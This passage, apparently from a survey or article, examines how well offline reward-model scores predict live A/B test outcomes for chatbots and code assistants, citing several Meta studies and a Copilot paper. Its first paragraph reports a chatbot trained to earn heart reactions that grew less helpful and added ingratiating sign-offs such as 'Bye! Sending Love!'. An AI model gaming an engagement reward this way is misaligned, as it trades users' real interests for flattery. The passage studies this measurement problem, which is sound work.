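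In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether users would react to an answer with a heart. Across ten versions of the company's chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in A/B tests. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, so the correlation is strong even allowing for the small sample. None of those ten versions had been trained to earn hearts. When the team trained the chatbot to earn them, heart reactions rose by up to 28%, but helpfulness scores fell, and strong optimization could lead the model to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

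*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), also from Meta, describes a clearer failure in a chatbot that plays characters. The reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. But in the A/B test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time, so the disagreement between the two models could have served as a warning. The team now aims to keep such win rates below 65%.

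A check against labels can quickly go out of date. In the same project, a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 was 60.8% accurate on that month's interactive conversations but only 50 to 51% accurate on the three later batches.

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger check, using 489 comparisons from 27 A/B experiments at Meta. The offline score came from a classifier trained to predict whether a user would return within six hours. The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if its interval and the A/B result's interval were both entirely above zero or both entirely below it. Like soft pairwise accuracy, this method allows for uncertainty in the human outcome, but it applies a strict threshold.

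The main test used 113 comparisons from eight experiments run after the team had finalized its method. The classifier alone got the direction of the effect wrong 31 times. A score that combined the classifier with a few facts about each model made no such errors. Its F1 score, which balances missed effects against false alarms, was 81.1%, compared with 34.3% for the classifier alone.

Most of that improvement came from accounting for whether the new model belonged to a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. All 31 errors occurred when the tiers differed. When both models were in the same tier, the F1 scores were 66.7% and 63.0%, too close to tell apart. An offline score can therefore be useful for comparing similar models but still rank very different ones in the wrong order. A reward model tested mostly on answers from models of similar ability carries the same risk.

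Offline tests of code-writing systems correlate less closely with human judgement. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares benchmark results with how much suggested code programmers accept and keep. It reports Spearman correlations between 0.07 and 0.36 for accuracy on multi-line completions. It also adjusts its significance tests for the number of metric pairs tried, which would be a useful safeguard in studies of reward models too.

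Even a perfect offline test may disagree with a live one, because users change what they ask when a model changes. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) analyzes this problem. In an invented example, an old model succeeds at 85% of routine tasks and 50% of difficult ones, and a new model succeeds at 90% and 60%. If 80% of the tasks users bring to the old model are routine, it succeeds 78% of the time. If users trust the new model with a larger share of difficult tasks, so that only 40% are routine, it succeeds 72% of the time. The new model is better at both kinds of task but has the lower success rate in the live test. A developer who sees offline and live results diverge should compare the prompts in the two tests before blaming the reward model or the measure.
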